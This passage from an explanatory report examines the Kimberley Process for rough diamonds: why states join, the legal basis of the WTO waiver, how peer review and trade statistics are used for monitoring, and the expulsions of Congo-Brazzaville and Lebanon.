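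States have continued to apply. The Czech Customs Administration's *Kimberley Process Member States* lists five countries that wanted to join but did not yet meet the requirements: Kenya, Morocco, Pakistan, Suriname and Uzbekistan. Uzbekistan has since joined.

The usual figure for the scheme's coverage, which News India Times repeated in November 2026, is 99.8 per cent of the world's rough diamond production. People sometimes quote it as a share of trade, but for trade Deccan Herald's *India to Chair Kimberley Process from January 1, 2026* gives "over 99 per cent".

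The production figure of 99.8 per cent is more precise than anyone can be about a good that is so often smuggled. EDGE Funders, a network of grant-makers, used it when the scheme had 45 participants, and the Kimberley Process used it when there were 56. Later members may have mined so few diamonds that the total hardly changed, or people may have kept copying an old number. It is much easier to believe that nearly all legal production is inside the scheme, since every large producer is a participant.

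Because m is close to 1, an outsider earns little more than kV. A government that once had to choose between two markets now has only one lawful market worth entering.

### The Montreal Protocol and the climate club

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with outsiders before the diamond scheme did. It requires its parties to ban imports of these chemicals from non-parties and, after a delay, exports to them. The club also had to be large from the start, because the treaty could enter into force only when ratified by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. In the model's terms, the negotiators set a minimum m of about 67 per cent, while the diamond negotiators relied on a common starting date and the concentration of the trade.

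A trade ban alone gave China and India only a weak reason to join, because both could make the chemicals for their large domestic markets and so had a high replacement share. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, and both countries joined within two years. The fund lowered c for the states that the ban affected least. This was less of a problem for diamonds, because a country without deposits cannot start mining them.

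The protocol also lets parties trade with a non-party if they find that it complies with the controls. The diamond scheme's core document has no such exception, although the American president's power to grant one-year exemptions is similar.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a milder penalty in 2015. Members of his "climate club" would commit to a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all goods from non-members. Members could still trade with outsiders, so they would not have to give up V(1 − m), and the club would not need half the market to be worth joining. If V is now a country's exports of all goods and t is the tariff rate, staying out costs roughly tVm, and joining pays when tVm is greater than c. A low tariff can be enough because it applies to everything the outsider sells to the club, whereas the diamond ban affects only diamonds.

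In Nordhaus's simulations, small tariffs kept a large club together when the carbon price was modest, but participation became much harder to sustain as the price rose. The same limit applies to diamonds. A penalty strong enough to make states accept rules that cost little to follow may be too weak if compliance becomes expensive.

Nobody has tried the climate club in the form that Nordhaus proposed, so his results depend on his model of how governments weigh costs and benefits. The Montreal Protocol is better evidence, and every UN member state has ratified it. However, its members also had money from the fund and increasingly good substitutes for the chemicals, so the trade ban was not their only reason to join.

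### The cost of admitting everyone

The diamond scheme had to be large for the ban to work. Its core document opens participation "on a global, non-discriminatory basis" to any applicant willing and able to meet the requirements, and the ban gives nearly every state in the trade a reason to apply. The founders therefore could not limit membership to governments that shared their view of the scheme's purpose.

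Under the same document, participants make decisions, including any change to the scheme's rules, by consensus. If they fail to agree, the chair holds consultations, but there is no vote. The 2026 participants include Russia and Ukraine, the United States and China, and both countries that mine diamonds and countries that sell them to consumers, so the consensus rule might do more harm than it would among a few like-minded governments.

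At the Kimberley Process participants' annual meeting in Dubai in November 2025, Western governments wanted the definition of a conflict diamond to cover armed forces that act for a state. Many African producers replied that this would politicise the scheme and weaken their sovereignty, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. The meeting ended in deadlock after five days. A year later in New Delhi, Ronnie VanderLinden, the president of the World Diamond Council, again urged the participants to settle the question.

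Each side has a commercial reason to stay in the scheme even while it blocks what the other wants. India's commerce secretary told the New Delhi meeting that members of the African Diamond Producers Association account for about 60 per cent of the world's rough diamond production, ANI reported. If they left, the scheme's polishers would have too few diamonds, and the producers would lose their main buyers.

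A different voting rule could ease this problem without making the club smaller. Under the Montreal Protocol, if the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can tighten the limits on chemicals already under control, and the decision binds all parties. But the diamond scheme is not a treaty, and a government that lost such a vote could refuse to change its laws. Some members also prefer the present rule. In November 2026 India, which then chaired the scheme, told an informal meeting of Security Council members that resource governance works best when it is voluntary and based on consensus, News India Times reported. Any participant that shares this view can block a change to the voting rule.

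## The WTO waiver for the ban on trade with outsiders

The ban that gives governments a reason to join the diamond scheme conflicts, at least on paper, with promises most of them had already made. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the basic treaty on goods of the World Trade Organization (WTO), prohibits members from banning one another's goods or favouring some members over others. A WTO member outside the diamond scheme could therefore complain that the participants were breaking the treaty. In May 2003 the WTO greatly reduced this risk by granting a waiver, which frees some members from a trade obligation for a set time.

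### The rules that the ban appears to break

Suppose a trader in Burkina Faso, which belongs to the WTO but not to the Kimberley Process, offers a parcel of rough diamonds to a buyer in Antwerp. The parcel has no Kimberley certificate, so Belgian officials must refuse it.

Article XI of GATT generally forbids members to ban imports or exports, though they may tax imports. Under the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I, any advantage that a member gives to one country's product must go to the like product of every WTO member. Article XIII adds that a member that restricts trade in a product must restrict it for all countries alike. Under the Kimberley Process, a rough diamond from Botswana can enter Antwerp with a certificate, while an identical stone from Burkina Faso cannot enter.

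In *The Waiver Power of the WTO*, the legal scholar Isabel Feichtner (2008) tested the European Union's diamond regulation against these articles. She concluded that the ban on outsiders' diamonds breaches all three unless a GATT exception excuses it.

### Public morals and human life

Article XX excuses measures "necessary" for certain purposes, including protecting public morals (paragraph a) and human life or health (paragraph b). To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO panels weigh how much it contributes to its purpose against how much it restricts trade, and ask whether a milder measure would have achieved the same purpose. Even if a measure is necessary, the government must not apply it in a way that discriminates unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail.

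The obvious defence of the ban, protecting human life under paragraph (b), may fail because the lives in danger were in Africa, not in the importing countries. Feichtner thought it highly doubtful that the paragraph covers the health of people in other WTO members.

She found public morals more promising. In a dispute over American gambling laws, a panel had defined them as "standards of right and wrong conduct maintained on behalf of a community or nation". Europeans may well think it wrong to help pay for a war by buying a diamond. The EU would then only have to show that certificates are necessary to keep rebels' diamonds out of its own shops, which is easier than showing that they prevent atrocities. A later case supports her reading. In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the EU's ban on seal products was necessary to protect public morals, though it found fault with the way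 the EU applied the ban to different countries.

The legal case for the diamond ban is also weakest on discrimination. A peaceful country outside the scheme, even with reliable certificates of its own, has no way to prove to a Belgian official that its stones are not conflict diamonds. Feichtner added that the main reason for a total ban was to push states to join the scheme, and Article XX does not list wide membership among its permitted purposes.

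Defenders of the ban reply that any state can join the scheme. They cite a 1998 ruling on American import rules for shrimp, in which the Appellate Body criticised the United States for imposing its rules without seriously negotiating with the countries affected. The diamond negotiators, by contrast, had invited everyone. But the Appellate Body also criticised the United States for requiring other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. The diamond scheme requires even more uniformity, since outsiders must join it to trade with members.

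The strength of the defence depends on the outsider. A total ban on diamonds from a peaceful country with poor controls is easy to justify, because smugglers would take rebel diamonds there, as UNITA's traders did in Zambia. The ban is much harder to justify against a country whose controls are as good as the participants' own. Such a country can normally join, but Chinese Taipei, a WTO member, is not a participant. The scheme has avoided a confrontation by noting on its list that Chinese Taipei meets the requirements.

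### Essential security and the UN Charter

Article XXI contains two exceptions that might apply. Paragraph (c) allows a member to take any action "in pursuance of its obligations" under the UN Charter for maintaining international peace and security. The Security Council's bans on diamonds from Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia created such obligations, but the Kimberley Process did not, because the Council never ordered states to join it. Resolution 1459 of January 2003 only "strongly supports" the scheme (quoted in ReliefWeb, 2003). The draft resolution in the UN General Assembly's *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (2025) likewise encourages the widest possible participation without requiring it. Feichtner argued that paragraph (c) covers only binding obligations, and the wording supports her reading.

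Paragraph (b) allows action that a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. For decades the United States and some other governments argued that each member could judge for itself whether its action met these conditions.

In 2019 a WTO panel rejected that view in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. It held that a state may define its own security interests in good faith, but that a panel can decide whether an emergency existed when the state acted. The measure must also have some plausible connection to the security interest. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was clearly an emergency.

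Other governments had less success with the security defence than Russia did in 2019. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but saw no connection between it and the Saudi failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In 2022 panels rejected the American security defence for tariffs on steel and aluminium, and for a rule that goods from Hong Kong carry a "China" label, because they did not think the international tensions were serious enough. WTO members adopted only the report on Russia. The losing governments appealed the others to the Appellate Body, which has not had enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019. The United States still rejects the panels' reading of the security exception.

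If later panels follow this reading, paragraph (b) gives the diamond ban little support. A government fighting rebels who sell diamonds could plausibly call its ban a security measure. It is harder to see what emergency would justify Belgium's refusal of stones from a peaceful outsider. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the scheme started. Even before these rulings, Feichtner found it implausible that the ban was essential to the security of the EU's own members.

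### What the waiver of May 2003 covers

Canada, Japan and Sierra Leone asked for a waiver on 11 November 2002, six days after the Interlaken meeting. By late February 2003 eleven members backed the request, including Australia, Brazil, Israel and the United States, according to Rediff's *WTO waiver for Kimberly norm on diamond trade* (2003). The WTO's Council for Trade in Goods endorsed it that month, citing the "extraordinary humanitarian nature of this issue", as the jewellery trade magazine JCK reported. The General Council adopted the waiver on 15 May 2003.

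The WTO's founding agreement allows waivers in "exceptional circumstances". Feichtner found that this condition had never limited waivers much in practice. The agreement requires only a three-quarters majority, but members have granted waivers by consensus since 1995. Each waiver must have an end date, and members must review it annually if it lasts more than a year.

The diamond waiver, backdated to 1 January 2003, suspends the main obligations of Articles I, XI and XIII. It covers only measures that are consistent with the scheme and "necessary" to prohibit trade in rough diamonds with non-participants. It applies to the members that requested it and to any other member that notifies the WTO, as the White House's *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003) explained to Congress. The EU and Switzerland believed the ban was lawful without a waiver, but notified anyway. The text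 accommodates their view by stating that the members grant the waiver for legal certainty, without deciding whether the ban would otherwise break the rules.

The waiver does not cover cases where one participant refuses uncertified diamonds from another, because its sponsors thought WTO rules already allowed this. Only WTO members can bring complaints under GATT, so the waiver matters only for bans on trade with WTO members outside the scheme. The Philippines is now one such member, although it was among the eleven that asked for the waiver.

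An outsider keeps some legal protection. If it thinks the ban unduly harms its trade, it can demand consultations and then take the matter to the General Council. It can also start a formal dispute, and may claim compensation for lost benefits even if the ban complies with the waiver. A panel could still have to decide whether a particular restriction was "necessary" and consistent with the scheme.

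### Extensions to 2030

The General Council has extended the waiver four times:

| Decision | Period covered |
|---|---|
| May 2003 | 1 January 2003 to 31 December 2006 |
| December 2006 | To 31 December 2012 |
| December 2012 | To 31 December 2018 |
| July 2018 | To 31 December 2024 |
| December 2024 | To 31 December 2030 |

The latest extension came about two weeks before the waiver would have expired. Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) reproduces the agenda for the General Council's meeting of 16 and 17 December 2024, which included the request. The Council granted the extension on 16 December, and it runs until 31 December 2030, according to the Council's agenda from a year later, quoted by the journalist D. Ravi Kanth (2025) in *WTO*.

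These dates matter in American law because the Clean Diamond Trade Act needed the president's certification to take effect and needs it to stay in force. President Bush certified the waiver in July 2003 for the period up to the end of 2006. The next certification came nearly three years after that period ended, when Obama (2009) confirmed in *Message from the President* that the waiver had been in effect all along and would last through 2012. For the extensions of 2012 and 2018, the legal notes in U.S. Congress' *Clean Diamond Trade* cite the WTO's decisions but no presidential certification. Bush's order had also invoked his emergency economic powers, so the ban did not depend entirely on the certifications.

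### Whether the waiver was necessary

The trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn argued in 2003 that the participants may not have needed a waiver, because GATT's exceptions might already excuse the ban, especially after the Security Council had supported the scheme. By asking for permission, governments risked suggesting that WTO law ranks above other international agreements, which he called a "superiority complex". He would have preferred a decision interpreting the existing rules as allowing the ban. But he welcomed the waiver's omission of trade between participants, because it implied that a WTO panel could take an agreement made outside the WTO into account. In his view, a group of WTO members can agree among themselves to set its rules aside as long as they do not affect the rights of others.

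That last condition is a problem for Pauwelyn's case. Participants have agreed to refuse one another's uncertified diamonds, so it would be odd for one of them to complain when another does so. Feichtner doubted even this argument, because the Interlaken declaration is not legally binding and the participants probably did not mean it to change their treaty rights. But the waiver covers the ban on diamonds from outsiders, who have agreed to nothing, so Pauwelyn has to rely on the exceptions to justify that ban. The public-morals defence might have succeeded, but a careful government had good reason not to depend on it.

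An interpretative decision would also have been harder to get. It formally requires the same three-quarters majority, but it would have set the meaning of the rules for every member, with no expiry date, so governments worried about trade bans on other goods would have had more reason to object. Feichtner noted that the WTO had never adopted such a decision by 2008.

Pauwelyn's worry about the signal has held up better. The EU claimed in 2003 that the ban was lawful even without the waiver, but it cites the waiver to justify its diamond controls in WTO's *European Union #229 (v.4)* (2024), a list of its trade restrictions. Britain does the same in WTO's *Royaume-Uni #6487 (v.4)* (2026), filed on 30 September 2026, and still cites the 2018 extension, which expired in 2024. The American law went further by making the WTO's permission one of two possible conditions for the ban, though nothing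 in GATT required Congress to include that condition.

Feichtner defended waivers on different grounds. She argued that conflicts between international rules often come from competing interests, which lawyers wrongly treat as technical. To judge the diamond ban, a trade panel would have to decide what the scheme was for, whether a total ban was necessary, and whether the negotiations had been fair. She doubted that panels could answer such questions competently or legitimately. In the waiver process, governments can argue about them openly and reach a binding decision.

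The diamond waiver gives her some support. Canada consulted 30 delegations in January 2003, and an informal meeting open to all members followed in February. Because waivers require consensus, any WTO member outside the scheme could have blocked the decision, but none did. The EU's trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, called the waiver a "clear demonstration of coherency in international rules", according to Agence Europe's *EU welcomes green light for "Kimberly" programme on war diamonds* (2003). But most members outside the scheme had few diamonds to sell and so little to lose, which makes the lack of objections weak evidence that the process can settle a serious conflict.

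Feichtner's other example, a waiver that made it easier to export cheap copies of patented medicines to poor countries, is a harder test of the waiver process. In December 2002 the United States blocked the draft because it wanted a shorter list of diseases. Members adopted the same text the following August, together with a chairman's statement that they would use the system in good faith. So members can overcome a veto, at least when the objecting government can accept a compromise. A government that the ban is meant to exclude has much less reason to give way, so a chip club that left out China, a WTO member, could hardly count on a waiver.

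## Monitoring by peer review and reported statistics

A participant with weak controls can sell its diamonds to every other participant, so the ban on trade with outsiders achieves little unless somebody checks each participant's controls. The Kimberley Process has no inspectors of its own, so it relies on annual reports that governments write about themselves, production and trade statistics, and visits by teams from other participants, the diamond industry and civil society.

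The scheme began before its negotiators had settled how to monitor it. NGOs warned that it would be undermined without compulsory monitoring, but the participants chose "voluntary peer review" when they met in Sun City, South Africa, in October 2003. According to JCK's *Kimberley Process Agrees to Peer Review*, the reasoning was that a government under suspicion would ask for a review to clear its name. That is plausible for an innocent government, but a guilty one has good reason to delay the visit.

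### What governments report

Annual reports are due by 31 March and describe the laws, offices and procedures a government uses to apply the scheme. The Working Group on Monitoring, a committee of participants and observers, reads them and summarises its findings for the annual meeting. A report can show that a country has no law against uncertified exports, but a government is unlikely to report bribery in its own export office.

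Statistics are harder to falsify, because another government holds figures for the same trade. The core document asks participants to publish their imports and exports every quarter and their production twice a year, by weight and value, within two months of each period's end. They must also count the certificates they issue and receive. In *Revealing the dark side of the moon*, Benson, a writer for the World Diamond Council, recalls that Russia had to declassify its production totals to meet these terms. Participants later agreed to base their trade figures on the certificates, which made countries' numbers easier to compare.

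The US Census Bureau has chaired the Working Group on Statistics since 2009. The totals are on a public website. The group reports gaps in the data to the annual meeting, which usually names the governments responsible in its final communiqué. According to Benson, governments that habitually fail to report can be suspended or expelled.

### Two tests for fraud

Suppose a country reports that it mined 100,000 carats in a year and imported 20,000, and its dealers began the year with 10,000 carats in stock. It could export at most 130,000 carats, and less if local cutters polished some of the stones. If it exported 180,000 carats, at least 50,000 have no recorded source. Smugglers may have brought them in from a neighbouring country, perhaps from an area that rebels control.

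The excess could also have an innocent cause, since officials may have missed some artisanal digging or mistyped a figure, or dealers may have held larger stocks than anyone realised. The core document does not ask participants to report stocks, so an analyst in another country has to guess at them. Adding up several years of figures helps, because a dealer can sell an old stone only once. If the same excess appeared five years in a row, old stocks could explain it only if dealers had started with another 250,000 uncounted carats.

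Smillie and his co-authors used a version of this test in 2000, when they compared Liberia's mining capacity with the diamonds that Belgium recorded as Liberian. The Kimberley Process removed Congo-Brazzaville in 2004 after a similar comparison showed that it was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for.

Dishonest officials can defeat the test by inflating the production figure. If they record the 50,000 smuggled carats as local output, the country reports 150,000 carats mined and the figures balance. This is easiest where people dig in river gravel and the government first learns of a stone when a dealer brings it to the export office. The analyst then has to judge whether the deposits could have yielded that much.

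The other test compares the exporter's figures with the importer's. Suppose country A reports sending 50,000 carats to country B under 40 certificates, while B reports receiving 62,000 carats from A under 46. The two governments can go through the certificate numbers to find out where the extra 12,000 carats came from:

| Certificates found only in B's records | Carats | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
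| 4 | 7,000 | Left A in December and reached B in January, so A counted them in the previous year |
| 1 | 2,000 | Mined in A but shipped from a third country, and a clerk in B entered the wrong one |
| 1 | 3,000 | A's export office has no record of issuing it |

Only the last certificate is suspicious. Someone may have forged it, or an official in A may have issued it and left it out of the register. The published totals would have shown the 12,000-carat gap but not the reasons for it, because the certificate numbers are in the two governments' own files.

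World totals can also look odd without any wrongdoing, because they count a stone again each time it crosses a border. India's commerce secretary put the world's rough diamond trade at $50.9 billion in 2025, according to ANI. But IANS reported that India, which cuts most of the stones, imported only about $11 billion worth that year.

Neither test detects a false price that buyer and seller have agreed on. The Freetown exporter and the Dubai buyer both recorded $250 a carat for stones worth $375. The undervaluation becomes visible only if the buyer resells the same stones at their real price. An analyst who sees in a trading centre's totals that stones leave at a higher price than they entered should look into it, but honest traders also sell for more than they paid. They may sort a mixed parcel and export only the best stones, or hold stones while the market price rises.

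### Guinea and Dubai

The best-known suspicious production figures came from Guinea, which borders both Sierra Leone and Ivory Coast. Guinea reported producing about 0.5 million carats in 2006, 1 million in 2007 and 3.1 million in 2008. Rebels held the diamond fields of northern Ivory Coast at the time, and the UN had banned Ivorian diamonds, so critics suspected that smugglers were passing Ivorian stones off as Guinean.

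Ivorian stones can't explain most of the increase, because estimates of Ivory Coast's output did not exceed a few hundred thousand carats a year. Guinea's reported production was worth about $50 million in 2007 and $54 million in 2008, so the extra two million carats added only about $4 million, or $2 a carat. Good gem stones from a neighbouring country would have added much more. The extra output may have consisted of very poor industrial stones, or somebody may have undervalued it or reported it wrongly. The figures are strong evidence of a problem in Guinea, but only weak evidence that rebels were involved.

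A review team visited Guinea in 2008, and campaigners complained the following year that its report was still unfinished. Reported production then fell to about 0.7 million carats in 2009. Belgium later paid for a project that combined statistical analysis with "footprints" of local diamonds in West Africa and elsewhere, according to the KP Civil Society Coalition. This was sensible, because only examining the stones themselves could have settled where Guinea's came from. The World Diamond Council's experts had similarly helped Ghana identify foreign diamonds among its exports.

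Partnership Africa Canada argued in 2014 that African diamonds entered Dubai at low declared values and left at much higher ones, and that companies used the difference to move profits out of the countries where the stones were mined. Sorting and ordinary trading margins could explain some of the increase, but national averages cannot show how much. Proving undervaluation would require an independent valuer and the invoices for the same parcels entering and leaving Dubai.

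The United Arab Emirates was not penalised over the dispute, and it became chair of the scheme in 2016. The civil society coalition boycotted the Kimberley Process that year in protest. The Emirates also sits on the monitoring and statistics groups, as do the World Diamond Council and civil society. A government can therefore help judge figures that include its own.

### How a review visit works

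Only a visit can show whether officials follow the procedures they describe on paper. Under the present rules, which date from 2019, each participant should receive a review visit at least once every five years (Benson, *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*). A visit takes place only if the government concerned invites the reviewers.

If there are credible signs that a participant is breaking the rules, the chair of the Kimberley Process can order a review mission on the monitoring group's recommendation, as happened with Zimbabwe in 2009. But under the core document, the government being investigated must consent to the mission and agree to its size, members, terms of reference and timetable.

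A visiting team normally has five members, drawn from a list of experts whom participants and observers nominate each year. The team should include people from government, industry and civil society, and no participant or observer may send more than two people. The team leader should have taken part in earlier visits and ideally speaks the host country's official language. Members are supposed to act as professionals rather than as representatives of whoever sent them. That may be difficult for an official whose country trades with the host or is due for a visit the following year.

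The host government's contact person for the scheme coordinates the visit, which usually lasts no more than a working week. The team can examine the certificate office and its records and travel to mines and customs posts. It must also follow up on the previous visit's recommendations. A week may be enough in a country with one airport and one diamond office, but in a country with thousands of diggers spread along its rivers, the team will see only a few sites. The hosts will know which sites weeks in advance.

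In its review of its first three years, the Kimberley Process (2006) called peer review one of its most important features, but conceded that visits would have missed some cases of "weak or total non-compliance" because the teams lacked time for in-depth research. Some participants and observers also doubted the accuracy of the statistics.

Participants and observers fund this monitoring themselves. According to the same review, they had volunteered the resources, and there were doubts about whether that could continue in the long term. A special fund has helped civil society groups from poorer countries join visits and missions. Governments that can spare experts and pay for their travel probably have more influence over who inspects whom.

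After the visit, the team leader sends a draft report to the chair and the government under review, and then a final version to the monitoring group. The core document sets a three-week deadline for missions. The report and the government's comments then go onto a section of the scheme's website that only participants and observers can read. The core document also calls for everyone involved to observe "strict confidentiality" about compliance matters.

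As a result, the public can read the trade and production totals, the communiqués and short summaries of some working group meetings, but usually not the annual reports or the findings of visits. In 2013 the participants decided to ask one another for permission to publish the non-confidential parts of these reports (Kimberley Process, *Johannesburg Plenary Communique 2013*, 2013), but each government could still refuse.

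### Overdue visits and missing reports

By 2019 the industry also wanted stricter checks. Fischler (2019), then president of the World Diamond Council, told the participants there was a "clear and current need" for a more stringent peer review, in which they would enforce their own standards more consistently. The participants revised the rules at that meeting.

Six years later, the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition criticised this monitoring in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), its closing statement at the Dubai meeting on 21 November. It said that some participants had never asked for a review visit or had gone 10 to 15 years without one, and that others sent no annual report, which left the coalition without even basic data. It also said that too many visits had become "tick-box" exercises that ignored corruption, environmental damage and the insecurity that feeds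 illegal trade.

The coalition did not give the countries' names or number, so we cannot tell from its statement how much of the trade goes unchecked. Fifteen years without a visit matters far more in a country with river diggings and armed groups than in one that imports a few parcels of diamonds a year. But even a ten-year gap is twice what the rules allow. The complaint about corruption also falls within the scheme's original purpose, because a bribed official can issue a genuine certificate for a rebel's diamonds.

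Benson had defended the system some years before this statement. He argued that peer review also exists to help governments improve their controls, so it is a mistake to see it mainly as a way to expose offenders. He said that many governments welcome visits for this reason, and that closed doors allow participants to speak openly. In his account, most of the difficult cases had improved after reviewers recommended a programme suited to the country, and governments cooperated because they would otherwise lose lawful access to the market.

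There is some evidence for this. After a review team made recommendations to Liberia in 2008, the European Community sent technical advisers to help its mining ministry carry them out. A government might have been less willing to admit its problems if the team had published them first. But this defence of confidentiality doesn't explain why some governments have had no visit at all. Confidentiality also makes Benson's claim of success hard to check, because outsiders cannot compare what reviewers recommended with what the government did.

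The workload may explain part of the delay. With 60 participants, a five-year cycle requires 12 visits a year, or 60 places for experts if each team has five. The scheme may never have kept up that pace. In July 2012, when the scheme had roughly 50 participants, the monitoring group's summary listed six visits: one that month, two scheduled and three being prepared for late 2012 or 2013. Annual reporting was more complete, with only one report still missing.

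Monitoring came up again in May 2026, when the participants met in Mumbai. ANI (2026) reported that they discussed how to strengthen it, along with statistics and transparency, but gave no figures for overdue visits or late reports. In New Delhi that November, the World Diamond Council's president asked them to agree on a budget for the permanent secretariat, IDEX Online reported. The plan had been for four staff in Botswana, who might eventually take over the statistics from the US Census Bureau. The president also asked for a final communiqué, which participants can issue only by consensus. A dispute over something else can therefore prevent the scheme from publicly naming governments that fail to report.

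## Suspension and expulsion from Congo-Brazzaville to the Central African Republic

When reviewers find that a government certifies diamonds it can't account for, the other participants' one serious penalty is to stop trading with it. A suspension halts some or all of a participant's certified trade, and an expulsion removes it from the list of participants.

### How a participant loses its place

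The core document explains how to raise a complaint but gives no criteria for expelling a participant. A government with a concern about another participant takes it to the chair, who must inform all participants and "enter into dialogue on how to address it". "Serious non-compliance" can trigger a review mission, but according to the KP Civil Society Coalition, the participants had still not defined the term in 2013.

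The early chairs had to improvise because no committee was responsible for judging existing participants. After an unconstitutional change of government in March 2003, the Central African Republic invited a mission to inspect its controls. The chair suspended the country until the participants could discuss the invitation in April. A mission visited in June and found the controls adequate, and the country regained its place shortly afterwards. The Participation Committee, which dates from the April meeting, could assess only applicants until October 2004, when the participants extended its mandate to non-compliance. The chair had needed guidance on such cases, according to the scheme's annual report, which Canada's UN ambassador sent to the General Assembly (Rock, 2004, *Letter dated 24 November 2004 from the Permanent Representative of Canada*).

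Since then, the monitoring group has passed its findings to the Participation Committee, which decides whether the country is still able and willing to meet the minimum requirements. If the committee decides the country is not, it gives the chair its reasons in writing and may recommend a response. The participants still make the final decision by consensus.

In its 2006 review, the Kimberley Process reserved exclusion for cases where keeping a participant would seriously endanger the scheme. It also warned against excluding a significant share of world production or trade, because outsiders might then set up a "parallel trading circuit". In the earlier model of the choice to join, expelling a country that mines a thousandth of the world's diamonds leaves the club's share of the market, m, almost unchanged. Expelling Russia, which mined 27 per cent of them by weight in 2012, would make the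 club less valuable to its members and give outsiders a major supplier. The penalty is therefore easiest to use against countries with a small share of the market.

The participants also discussed a full suspension mechanism and criteria for readmission for that review, but could not agree on one. According to the KP Civil Society Coalition, they reached an agreement in 2007 and first used it in 2013. Their milder options were to recommend changes, offer technical help or announce publicly that a country's reports were late. They expelled no one between 2004 and 2013, and in 2009 they declined to suspend Zimbabwe over its Marange fields, although a review mission had recommended it.

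### Congo-Brazzaville

Congo-Brazzaville lies across the Congo River from the much larger Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the world's main diamond producers. Congo-Brazzaville joined the Kimberley Process in 2003 because it had passed the required regulations. Nobody then assessed how applicants enforced their rules, according to Global Witness' *Kimberley Process Gets Some Teeth*.

A review mission led by Abbey Chikane, the chairman of the South African Diamond Board, visited Congo-Brazzaville with the government's consent from 31 May to 4 June 2004. Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004) put the country's production at about 50,000 carats a year and its exports at between four and five million. The journalist Balint-Kurti (2004) cited the mission's confidential findings in *Congo Suspended From World* and reported exports of 5.2 million carats a year, about 100 times estimated production.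 Old stocks or clerical errors could hardly explain a gap that large, and Congo had reported no production or imports that would account for it.

The investigators concluded that smugglers had brought in nearly all the stones from neighbouring countries. Congolese officials had then sent them through Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates to avoid the stricter controls in Antwerp. In Switzerland they declared an average value of $0.98 a carat, compared with an average market price of $75.90.

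That comparison may exaggerate the undervaluation. Exports from the Democratic Republic of Congo, the most likely source of many of the stones, averaged about $24 a carat in 2003. At that price, 5.2 million carats would have been worth about $124 million, compared with about $5 million at the Swiss price.

On 9 July 2004 the scheme's Canadian chair, Tim Martin, removed Congo-Brazzaville from the list of participants. Based on his notice, the European Commission deleted the country from the EU's own list, which barred its diamonds from Antwerp. The Congolese government denied the allegations and called the decision arbitrary. Louis-Marie Djama, an official at the mining ministry, said he couldn't see what conflict diamonds could enter his country. Even if he was right, the mission only had to prove that Congo was certifying stones whose origin it could not explain, not that any stone had financed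 rebels.

Congo-Brazzaville's expulsion probably moved some diamonds back into official channels, but a few weeks of figures aren't enough to tell how many. Across the river, the Democratic Republic of Congo's diamond exports rose by $20 million a month that summer, to $81 million in July, according to the report that Rock sent to the UN. If the entire increase had come from stones that previously went through Brazzaville, they would have been worth about $46 a carat, which is plausible. But the expulsion came nine days into July, and the Democratic Republic's exports had already grown by 62.5 per cent in 2003, while the Brazzaville route was still open.

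Expulsion didn't end Congo-Brazzaville's exports either. Global Witness (2005) found in Lebanese customs data that Lebanon had imported $156 million of Congolese rough diamonds in February and March 2005. Both countries were outside the scheme by then, so the trade was legal. The amount is doubtful, because a Lebanese official confirmed the shipments but said they had been artificially overvalued, and the March figure was suspiciously round, at exactly $66 million. Still, the trade was a small version of the parallel trade that the 2006 review later warned about.

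In September 2004, the Participation Committee set out the conditions for Congo-Brazzaville's return. The country had to revise its law, strengthen its internal controls and obtain an independent estimate of its production, according to the European Commission's letter to the UN (Valenzuela, 2007, *Letter dated 13 November 2007 from the Head of the Delegation*). The estimate was probably the most useful of the three because it gave reviewers a figure to compare with future exports. Stéphane Chardon, who chaired the working group handling the case, said that a government must be able to trace diamonds from the mine to the point of export (Deibert, 2007, *Blood Diamonds No Longer Congo-Brazzaville's Best Friend*).

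Experts who visited Congo-Brazzaville found significant progress, the NZ Herald reported. The participants readmitted the country in Brussels on 8 November 2007, more than three years after removing it. Its last documents had arrived that morning, according to The Namibian's *Congo readmitted to Kimberley Process against blood diamonds*.

Expulsion worked well against Congo-Brazzaville because the country had hardly any diamonds of its own. Its main asset was the right to issue certificates, which lost most of its value when participants stopped accepting them. Diamonds mined elsewhere could still reach the market lawfully through their country of origin.

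### Lebanon

Lebanon, the buyer in that trade, had lost its own place in the scheme in April 2004. The scheme had listed it by mistake in July 2003, before the necessary legislation was in force, and nobody noticed for several months. Although this was much easier to fix than smuggling, Lebanon took 17 months to put the law into effect and rejoin.

In July 2005 Global Witness asked the participants to keep Lebanon out until it had declared its stocks of rough diamonds and explained the Congolese imports. The participants readmitted Lebanon that September. The Kimberley Process's *Final Communique 2010 Jerusalem* (2010) named Lebanon and Venezuela for failing to submit annual reports and called on them to meet their commitments "as a matter of urgency", but Lebanon remained a participant. Its first removal had forced Lebanon to pass a law, but could not ensure that officials would keep applying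 the scheme's rules.

### Ivory Coast and Ghana

Suspending Ivory Coast would have achieved nothing, because its government had already banned diamond exports in November 2002, two months after a civil war broke out. It issued no certificates, so participants could not lawfully import Ivorian diamonds from the day the scheme began. In December 2005 the UN Security Council barred all UN members from importing them.

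The rebels held the main diamond fields, around Séguéla and Tortiya, and digging there continued. In 2006 the Kimberley Process estimated production at about 200,000 carats a year, and it later gave a range of 100,000 to 250,000. UN experts valued the production at up to $23 million a year and considered it an important source of income for the rebels. It was small compared with world production of 176 million carats, so it was easy to hide in another country's exports.

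The participants tried to make Ivorian diamonds harder to hide. Ghana, Guinea, Sierra Leone and Togo agreed to record the characteristics of their diamonds on the back of each certificate, so that experts could look for Ivorian stones among them. The chair also asked participants to report suspicious shipments. By October 2006 only one participant had reported a confiscation, of a single shipment. The Ivorian government complained to the 2006 review that its diamonds were still reaching the international market and that the people involved had gone unpunished.

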